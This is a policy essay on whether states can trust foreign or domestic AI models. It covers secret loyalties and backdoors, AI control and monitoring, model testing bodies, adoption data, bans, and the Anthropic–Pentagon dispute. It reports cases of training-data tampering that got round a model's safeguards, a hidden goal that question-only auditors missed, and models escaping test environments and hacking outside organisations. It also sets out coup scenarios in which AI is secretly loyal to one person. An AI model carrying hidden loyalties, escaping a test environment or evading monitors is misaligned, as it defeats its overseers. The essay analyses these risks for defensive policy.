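The closest thing to a public case of secret loyalty involves an American model. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a politically sensitive question. xAI said it had not intended this and that the model had inferred it should do so from knowing who made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty in the strict sense. Users caught it because they could see the model's searches, and there would have been no such searches to see if the model had absorbed Musk's opinions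 in training.

Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with a model, since they have money, hackers and a record of attacking nuclear and industrial systems. They consider insiders moderately likely to do so. An insider might be an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, or a chief executive, who can often override security controls. Terrorist groups would probably manage only crude attacks. An AI system with goals its developers never intended might also one day tamper with its successor's training.

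They are writing for the US government, so they mostly worry about somebody corrupting American models. The health ministry also has to consider the maker and the maker's government, who wouldn't need to break in. China's government could try to use Chinese companies' legal duty to assist its intelligence services. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that American AI companies depend on the executive branch for contracts, access to chips and antitrust decisions. A company may therefore try to please officials without being asked. This is an argument about motives and opportunities, though, and nobody has shown that either government has done it.

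### Defences when the maker is the suspect

Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped. The maker can secure its computers so that nobody can secretly replace the weights or alter the training data. It can also check the training text for tampering and record where each part came from. Auditors can examine the finished model. Users can assume that the model may be compromised and limit what it can do, an approach called AI control.

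Only the maker can secure its own computers and vet its data, so these measures protect a customer against spies and rogue employees but not against the maker. AI control is more useful to the ministry because it doesn't depend on the maker's honesty. The ministry could log everything its agent does, keep it on a network with no outside connection, and let it draft letters but not send them.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several companies and using them to check each other's work. A dependent state worried about models' loyalty to a government could go further than they do and pair an American model with a Chinese one instead of using two American ones, because the same government is unlikely to have influenced both.

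Monitoring is more likely to catch dramatic acts than small ones. A log would show an agent copying ten thousand patient files, but probably wouldn't reveal that a model recommended a slightly worse medicine to one patient in fifty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that an attacker inside the company that built a model could corrupt the model that monitors it. It therefore advises governments to get their testing tools from someone other than that company.

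### Why finding nothing is weak reassurance

There is no solid public evidence that a Chinese company has deliberately put a backdoor into a model it released. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case in which an outside security researcher tampered with text that DeepSeek's R1 was trained on, so that users could get round the model's safeguards. DeepSeek was the victim in that case, though its customers also had reason to worry.

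A second case is more ambiguous. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time, but about 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. The difference could be the result of sabotage, but CrowdStrike thought it more likely that training the model to follow the Party's line had unintentionally damaged its behaviour. The company measured the behaviour quite precisely but couldn't establish whether anyone had intended it.

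How much a clean test should reassure the ministry depends on how likely the test was to find a backdoor if one existed. Let p be the ministry's estimate, before testing, that the model contains a backdoor, and d the chance that the test would detect it. If the test finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the estimate becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance that the model has a backdoor at 5%. If the test catches 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 0.5%. A test that catches only 10% lowers it to about 4.5%, so it is hardly worth running.

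The chance that testing reveals a rare behaviour can be very small. A tester who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of seeing something the model does once in a million conversations. A national health service using the model could have a million conversations in a few weeks. A deliberate backdoor would be even harder to find, because whoever planted it could choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and would have good reason to save it for a crisis.

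A maker also has reasons to hesitate before planting a backdoor. Thousands of people study the popular Chinese open-weight models, and the maker can't recall copies that may later incriminate it. One proven backdoor could destroy the company's business abroad and damage every other Chinese AI company. These reasons count for less if the government gives the order and considers the moment important enough.

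There is also no solid public evidence of a deliberate backdoor in an American frontier model. This lack of evidence should reassure a foreign customer even less, because outsiders can't examine the weights of the leading American models.

### What outsiders can inspect

With a closed model, a tester can usually do little more than ask questions and read the answers. The maker can see the questions, might recognise the tester's account, and can change the model the day after the test. Customers usually have to trust the company about which version they are using, though Banerjee and Aarne propose that makers should be able to prove this to users.

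An open-weight model stays the same unless the ministry changes it. The ministry can use a short digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that it is running exactly what the testers examined. Researchers can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it treats one company or politician differently from similar ones, though it is hard to tell a loyalty from ordinary knowledge about a famous person. Banerjee and Aarne report that such methods can often catch backdoors that questioning the model misses.

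A few developers also publish what their models learned from. The best-known European example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. If Apertus gave a strange answer about a medicine, a researcher could search the data for a possible source.

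| | Closed model | Open weights | Open weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Yes, but the maker can see them | Yes, in private | Yes, in private |
| Confirm that the tested version is the one in use | Only with the maker's help | Yes | Yes |
| Study the model's internal activity | Only if the maker allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to the text behind it | No | No | Sometimes |
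| Repeat the training | No | No | In principle, at great cost |

FAI describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. One failed team is a small sample, but most outside auditors work under the same restriction.

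Publishing the training data doesn't rule out tampering either. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone could read, and Banerjee and Aarne think that even extremely accurate filters would miss enough tampered text to affect a model. Customers also have to trust that the developer published everything it used. If they repeated the training and got different weights, that wouldn't prove foul play, because two runs on the same data don't normally produce identical weights.

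Apertus is also much less capable than the frontier models. The ministry might accept that for appointment letters but not for medical advice, for which it would then have to choose a more capable model that it can't inspect as thoroughly.

### Who should do the testing

Most countries don't test frontier models thoroughly themselves, so they read the results others publish. Much of what they read comes from CAISI, a US government body, so its tests of Chinese models come from a rival government.

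A hostile tester can be useful because it has reason to look hard for faults, and anyone with enough computers can repeat its tests on an open-weight model. CAISI has published results that don't suit the US government, including the low cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Its measurements seem more trustworthy than what politicians have said about them.

The centre's position has become less secure. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation but gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety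 Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily.

In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Any pause in reports on Chinese models was brief. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after finishing it, and the Kimi K3 results followed within a week.

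On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick. He asked why the White House had removed both directors, why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why officials had blocked it from publishing reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although Trump's own AI plan required it to study them. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results.

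Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied largely on press reports. His letter says both that Fall resigned and that the White House ousted him. He also presented Kimi K3's escape from a test environment as a sign of Chinese danger. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* adds that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently escaped too and gone on to hack outside organisations, which Kimi K3 did not try to do. But concern about CAISI extends beyond Democrats. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) had called for more of its research.

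Joint testing with Britain helps somewhat, because a second team can catch mistakes and the US government would find it harder to bury a result that Britain also has. But the two governments are close allies, and they published the Kimi K3 work as a single preliminary assessment, so it doesn't count as two independent checks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

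FAI points out that CAISI and the other American bodies that could look for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president they work for. More staff or better methods wouldn't solve this problem. FAI wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps within its audit office, and suggests that nonprofits start testing commercial models in the meantime.

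An evaluator under Congress would make American government more accountable, but it would do less for foreigners. If it found that a model quietly favoured the United States over Canada, it might not see a problem, or might not tell Ottawa. The same could happen if a Chinese evaluator found that a model favoured China. Dependent states could learn about weak safeguards from almost any competent tester, but they would need their own testers to check whether a model favours the country where it was made. Those testers could start on the Chinese open-weight models immediately, but they would need the makers of the leading American models to give them access to the models' internals first.

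## How trust affects which models are adopted

Few buyers can test a model as thoroughly as a government laboratory can, so many probably judge it partly by the country it comes from. But distrust of a country doesn't seem to strongly affect which models people use. Surveys find a lot of distrust of China, yet developers now download Chinese open-weight models more than American ones.

### Whom people say they trust

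Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a survey that asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted each of the three powers to regulate AI effectively. A companion chapter, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), covers trust in people's own governments to do the same. The figures are medians across countries.

| Trusted to regulate AI effectively? | Yes | No |
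|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely by country and age. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics did not. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, but only 7% of Japanese adults trusted it. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those over 50.

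Trust in a country to regulate AI seems to depend heavily on what people think of that country in general. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. People's views of America may have shaped their answers more than their views of AI. Pew also asked about governments as regulators, and someone could distrust US regulation and still like ChatGPT. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, according to IT-Online, a year before the United States cut off Anthropic's models.

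An experiment could isolate the effect of a model's nationality by showing everyone the same answer and telling half that an American model wrote it and half that a Chinese model did. Marketing researchers have long run similar experiments on other products. Peeter Verlegh and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp combined many of their results in "A Review and Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Research" (1999) and found that a product's stated origin affected people's opinion of its quality more than their intention to buy it. AI models may differ from those products, but the finding is a reason to expect a gap between what people say about Chinese AI and what they use.

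### Why the download figures differ

Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, said in its spring review that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year (Hugging Face, 2026). daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share as 36.5%. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, quoted in Quartz, put China much lower, at 17.1%, and the United States at 15.8%, between August 2024 and August 2025.

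The lower figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, in which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's full download records. They counted at most one download per user per day, and only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. They assigned each download to the country of whoever had uploaded the model. Models uploaded by individuals with no stated affiliation accounted for 33.8% of the downloads, and those uploaded by international online groups accounted for another 23.8%.

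Many of these uploaders repackage other people's models. The biggest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads. A download of its compressed copy of Alibaba's Qwen counts for an online group and not for China. Leaving out both categories raises China's share to about 40% (17.1 out of the remaining 42.4 points) and the American share to about 37%. These shares are very close to Hugging Face's, though the periods differ and Hugging Face doesn't explain how it calculated its figures.

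The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* uses the same project's data but reports a wider gap, with 44.2% for China, 27.9% for the United States and only 13.9% for individual users. It probably credits downloads of adapted models to the company that made the original, which is one of the two counting methods Longpre and colleagues describe.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models, excluding image generators and other specialised types. It attributed 1.15 billion downloads to Chinese models by March 2026, 723 million to American models and 163 million to European models.

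| Count | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, by uploader | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Same count, without uploaders who have no country | August 2024 to August 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand, main language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

All four counts put China ahead, but none measures how much people use a model. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while a testing program may download the same small model every hour. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights received 83% of all-time downloads. Such models are useful for sorting or searching text but are far less capable than frontier models. The counts also group models by the maker's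 country, so they don't show how many of the downloads came from abroad, and they leave out closed models.

### Requests and apps

OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, comes closer to measuring use. It counts the tokens that models read and write. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens going to leading open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Chinese open models averaged only about 13% of tokens across all models, including closed ones, over the year covered by an earlier OpenRouter study, according to Quartz. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 60% of American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

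OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, however. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because it covers a limited range of users and over-represents models that are hard to get elsewhere. A bank with a contract for ChatGPT would normally send its requests straight to OpenAI or through its cloud provider, so they wouldn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Requests that a company handles on its own computers are missing too, which makes Chinese models look less popular than they are.

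Although Chinese models lead among developers choosing a model to build on, American companies still lead in apps for the general public, and are well ahead in their own country. Quartz cites a survey in which 36% of Americans used ChatGPT every week, 26% used Google's Gemini and 14% used Microsoft's Copilot. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese services' share of worldwide traffic rose from 3% to 13% within two months.

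Trust could explain part of this difference. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends personal data to China, while a developer who runs DeepSeek's weights in Ohio doesn't. But ChatGPT was famous years before its Chinese rivals, and habit may matter at least as much as trust.

European models don't fit easily with the idea that people choose the models they trust. The EU was the most trusted foreign regulator in Pew's survey, yet European models had only 8% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. However, the public's views may differ from those of the developers who download models, and good regulation doesn't make a model more capable.

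### Three American companies

The fullest account of why companies choose Chinese models is a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The committees had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

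Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. In an April letter to Airbnb's chief executive, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China quoted his public description of Qwen as "fast and cheap".

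The food delivery company DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on running each. It estimated that replacing one model, which was built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Alibaba has very little leverage over Airbnb by the measure used earlier, because Airbnb already has the weights and owes Alibaba no money.

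Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified Kimi as the underlying model. Until then, Cursor customers who distrusted Chinese AI could not act on that distrust. Anysphere's executives said Kimi had done best in their tests, and Quartz reports that Composer 2 cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

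Price was a large part of the appeal for all three. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, Uren notes, though RAND's estimate was four to six times. Suppose a company would pay $300,000 a year for an American model. A Chinese model would cost $10,000 at a thirtieth of the price, or $75,000 at a quarter, so the company would have to value avoiding it at $290,000 or $225,000 a year to stay with the American one. This assumes that the models need the same number of tokens for a task, which they often don't. The chairs' report also doesn't give the cost of running a model on one's own servers.

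The companies care about flexibility too. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could retrain open models on its own data and change how they behaved. American companies also release open-weight models, but the best of them came tenth in the latest ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese models.

Distrust did affect how the companies used the models. They ran them on American servers, and the chairs accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. In Baier's terms, it relies on the models without trusting the people who made them. Heavy use of Chinese models therefore isn't good evidence that buyers trust China. Open weights may have spread so fast partly because they require less trust than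 a closed service.

### What the chairs want and what critics say

The chairs made 12 recommendations. They want Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also want these models kept out of the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Recipients of federal cybersecurity grants could not spend the money on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Software suppliers would have to list the models inside their products, a rule that would have revealed the origin of Composer 2 from the start. The chairs also propose a national programme to build better American open-weight models, with public computing power and government customers.

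The chairs' proposals on procurement rest on the report's weakest claim, that Chinese models are dangerous to the companies that use them. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy". It warns that ordinary tests may miss problems, which is true of any model. Some of the chairs' most alarming evidence concerns criminals. The chairs describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a DeepSeek model, and cite an estimate that someone could strip most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400. Both problems are serious, but stopping Airbnb from using Qwen to summarise support calls wouldn't solve either, since attackers could still download the weights.

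Just Security published *Test, Standardize, Restrict* in August, when Washington was already debating a ban. The article, whose author had also written a report for CNAS, agrees that the models are risky but argues that a general ban would fail because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It adds that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Instead, it recommends that the government test the models first, turn the results into standards, and then restrict particular models or uses. It estimates that regular testing would cost about $60 million a year.

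Many technology companies oppose any restrictions on open-weight models. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that these models increase competition among model makers, cloud companies and chip companies, and prevent customers from becoming locked in to one supplier. Microsoft has a financial interest in this argument because it earns money from hosting other companies' models, but DoorDash's ability to switch quickly supports the point about lock-in.

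The proposal for American open-weight models has met less resistance. Uren thinks it is the best idea in the report, because companies that can get a good American model at a similar price will leave Chinese ones without a ban. If he is right, most of these buyers have no strong preference about a model's nationality.

### Government bans

The most common kind of ban applies to officials' devices and systems. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of its sudden success in January 2025, and the Czech Republic followed that July. The United States did the same for civilian federal agencies in an order it made public in October 2026, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. India's finance ministry told its staff in early 2025 to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers because it worried about confidential documents being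 sent outside the ministry, whether to an American company or a Chinese one.

Procurement bans also limit what a government's suppliers may use. The annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 restricted DeepSeek's AI both on the Pentagon's own systems and in its contractors' work. The House chairs would extend the restrictions to all Chinese models and all federal contracts. A company that sells software to both the government and private customers might then drop Chinese models everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

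Some governments have restricted the public's access to an AI service. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025, both over their handling of personal data. ChatGPT returned after about a month, once OpenAI had made changes. South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months in 2025. These measures applied to the apps, so people could still download DeepSeek's weights.

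China has gone furthest in restricting which models the public can use. Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register their models, and the approved models have overwhelmingly been Chinese. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China, although iPhones elsewhere could pass questions to ChatGPT. American companies also refuse to serve China. OpenAI, for example, began blocking requests from there in July 2024. Low use of American models in China is therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese users trust them.

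Italy's first ban, on ChatGPT, gives some evidence of what happens when a government blocks a service. "The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology" (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more. The ban apparently cut use of ChatGPT only until people found a way back to it. Few of them would have had a good substitute at the time, so a ban on one of today's many similar models might cause less disruption and evasion.

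The threat of a ban can also change companies' plans. Mint reports that Anysphere told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. That is only an intention, and politics may not be the only reason. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and develops the rival Grok models, so it would have a commercial reason to replace Kimi even if Congress did nothing.

### The Huawei precedent

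Governments have faced a similar choice before, over Huawei's equipment for mobile networks. In August 2018, Australia effectively excluded suppliers likely to be subject to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions that conflict with Australian law. The announcement didn't name Huawei. Australia judged suppliers by what their home governments could order them to do, so it didn't need to find a fault in Huawei's equipment.

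Britain tried inspecting Huawei's equipment before it decided to ban it from 5G networks. From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw, checked the company's equipment and code. The centre's oversight board reported serious engineering faults in 2019 but didn't blame them on Chinese state interference. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. Six months later it reversed the decision and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, because new American sanctions had cut the company off from the chips it used and British officials no longer thought they could vouch for the replacements. American power over the chip supply thus helped determine which Chinese equipment Britain could buy.

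These decisions changed what operators bought in the countries that made them, but slowly and at great cost. The House chairs point out that a congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. Many operators in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America kept buying from Huawei, and the research firm Dell'Oro still ranked it as the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment in 2024.

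AI models are harder to find than Huawei's radios because developers copy, adapt and rename them, so the chairs think they will also be harder to remove. But once found, a model is usually much cheaper to replace. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, whereas replacing radios requires work on towers. An operator also depends on Huawei for spare parts and updates, while downloaded weights keep working without their maker. The Huawei precedent fits better where a Chinese company also supplies the data centre and the cloud service. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that China will profit from free models this way, by giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them.

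The Just Security article suggests two American decisions as precedents for AI policy. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted a category of technology, internet-connected cars and their parts, if the supplier was under Chinese or Russian control. Restricting technology by category would let the government exclude Chinese AI models from power stations without banning them from restaurants.

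Other countries could apply the same reasoning to American models. After June 2026, a government that used Australia's test would have to ask whether Washington can direct an American company to act against its foreign customers' interests. It could still conclude that the United States is the safer supplier, since American courts and newspapers are more independent than Chinese ones, but it would be comparing degrees of risk from both countries.

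### What buyers did after June 2026

A retired intelligence officer's July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), calls trust the American advantage that is hardest for others to copy. It argues that many partners will choose American AI if Washington offers dependable access. Pew's survey suggests a smaller advantage than the article implies. The United States was 10 percentage points ahead of China in median trust, but even before the suspension, more people distrusted the United States than trusted it.

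If trust were the main advantage, customers should have started leaving once Washington damaged it. An article from the Washington think tank CEPA says that European and Asian customers are now looking elsewhere, but it gives no figures. It also claims that China has the larger share of the global AI market, which may be true of open-weight downloads but doesn't fit what is known about apps. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% after it released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. That shows investors expected the company to gain customers, though perhaps only because the model was good.

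Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* argues that a break from American technology is already under way. Its main evidence is that people in poorer countries increasingly use cryptocurrency to get around Western banks. This is weak evidence about the adoption of AI models, because a family in Lagos that saves in digital dollars is making a very different decision from a ministry choosing a model for its hospitals.

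Governments' statements have been mixed. Axios reports that the EU stressed digital sovereignty after the order, but that 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI in the same month. An official from the United Arab Emirates, which wants both American technology and more autonomy, told Axios it was "too early to tell" what the episode would mean.

The OpenRouter figures can't show whether the order moved customers to Chinese models. Chinese models already dominated open-model traffic there in January, five months before the order, and the 60% figure for August covers requests from the United States, where customers had less reason to fear being cut off for their nationality. Two strong and cheap Chinese models also came out that summer. GLM-5.2 appeared the day after the order and, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, performed within one percentage point of leading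 American models at about a fifth of the price. Kimi K3 followed in July. Even a sharp rise in Chinese models' share after the order could have come from price and quality alone.

A better test would compare how much foreign and American customers spent on American models before and after 12 June. Both groups lost Fable 5, and both could buy the new Chinese models, but foreigners had much more reason to worry about another order. If foreigners' spending grew more slowly than Americans', lost trust would be a likely cause. The AI companies have those figures. Part of the effect might not show up until 2027, because large customers often sign contracts for a year or more and, as at DoorDash, may need months to replace a model built into a larger system.

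## How a model's origin shifts power inside a country

The June 2026 suspension strengthened calls in Europe for domestic models, which neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch off. But someone in the country would still own such a model, run it and decide who may use it. In the United Arab Emirates, a government research institute makes the Falcon models, and the national security adviser, who is the president's brother, chairs the leading AI company, G42. Having its own AI makes the UAE less dependent on foreigners, but much of the control goes to people who were already powerful. A domestic model spreads power only if several groups in the country can use it, check it or refuse to work on it.

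### Coups without supporters

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within three hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

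Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and each of them can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the small research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader could replace the people with systems trained to obey one person. The leader would then need no supporters to seize power, and strikes or civil disobedience afterwards might achieve little because the economy would no longer depend on the strikers. The leader could eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

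A coup could happen without anyone planning it at the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival country is doing the same. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't teach them which to put first when the two conflict. Years later the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots obey it.

Forethought describes two other routes to a coup. The people who build AI could make it secretly loyal to someone, or a few of them could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

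The full argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields, and on robots that can fight. Models have become much better at hacking since Forethought published it in April 2025, but no army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines. The argument applies sooner to office work. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, and many more informers, partly because people had to read the letters and write the reports. A language model can already do much of that reading and writing.

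AI doesn't have to be more obedient than a soldier, because a model can refuse orders. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to make their models follow the law, and a model that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The model's origin matters here because it affects who decides which orders the model refuses.

### Who controls each kind of model

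| Kind of model | Who can withdraw it | Who can change it | Who can use it without anyone's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed model | The foreign maker or its government | The foreign maker | Only the foreign maker |
| Foreign open-weight model on domestic computers | Whoever runs the computers, but only their own copy | Anyone with the weights and enough computers | Anyone with the weights and enough computers |
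| Home-made closed model | The domestic maker or the country's own government | The domestic maker, perhaps under government pressure | The domestic maker, and the government if it owns the maker or can compel it |

*Author's analysis. It covers practical control and leaves out what the law forbids.*

Suppose a new government tells the health ministry to use its AI agent to list every patient who has asked about abortion. If the agent runs on a foreign closed model, the model might refuse, or its maker might suspend the ministry's account. Dependence on a foreign company would then protect patients from their own government. But the patients didn't choose that company, and it could just as easily block something they wanted.

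If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its engineers can train the refusal away, and no foreign company can stop them. The patients would have to rely on the engineers, the courts and the press for protection. But a newspaper or an opposition party could run the same model without asking the ministry.

Patients have some protections against the domestic maker of a closed model that they lack against a foreign one. They can sue the company in their own courts and vote for politicians who would regulate it. But their government can also threaten the company with the loss of its contracts, or order it to comply. The best-documented conflict of this kind took place in the United States, which makes the frontier models that most other countries import.

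### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the talks.

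On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

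Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even ones unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

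Some agencies stopped using Claude within hours. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them, and the company expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force. A government can evidently put great pressure on a domestic AI company without owning any part of it, because it is a large customer and can frighten other customers.

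### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California it challenged a designation under a 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. Lin blocked them all on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the dispute as being over whether a private company or the Pentagon should decide what the Pentagon's AI tools can safely do. She didn't settle that question, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

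On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government then argued instead that the company might tamper with a later version. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Lin's order, the government's case set Anthropic apart only by a lack of trust in the company.

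The other lawsuit went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

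The wording of the laws helps explain the different results. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

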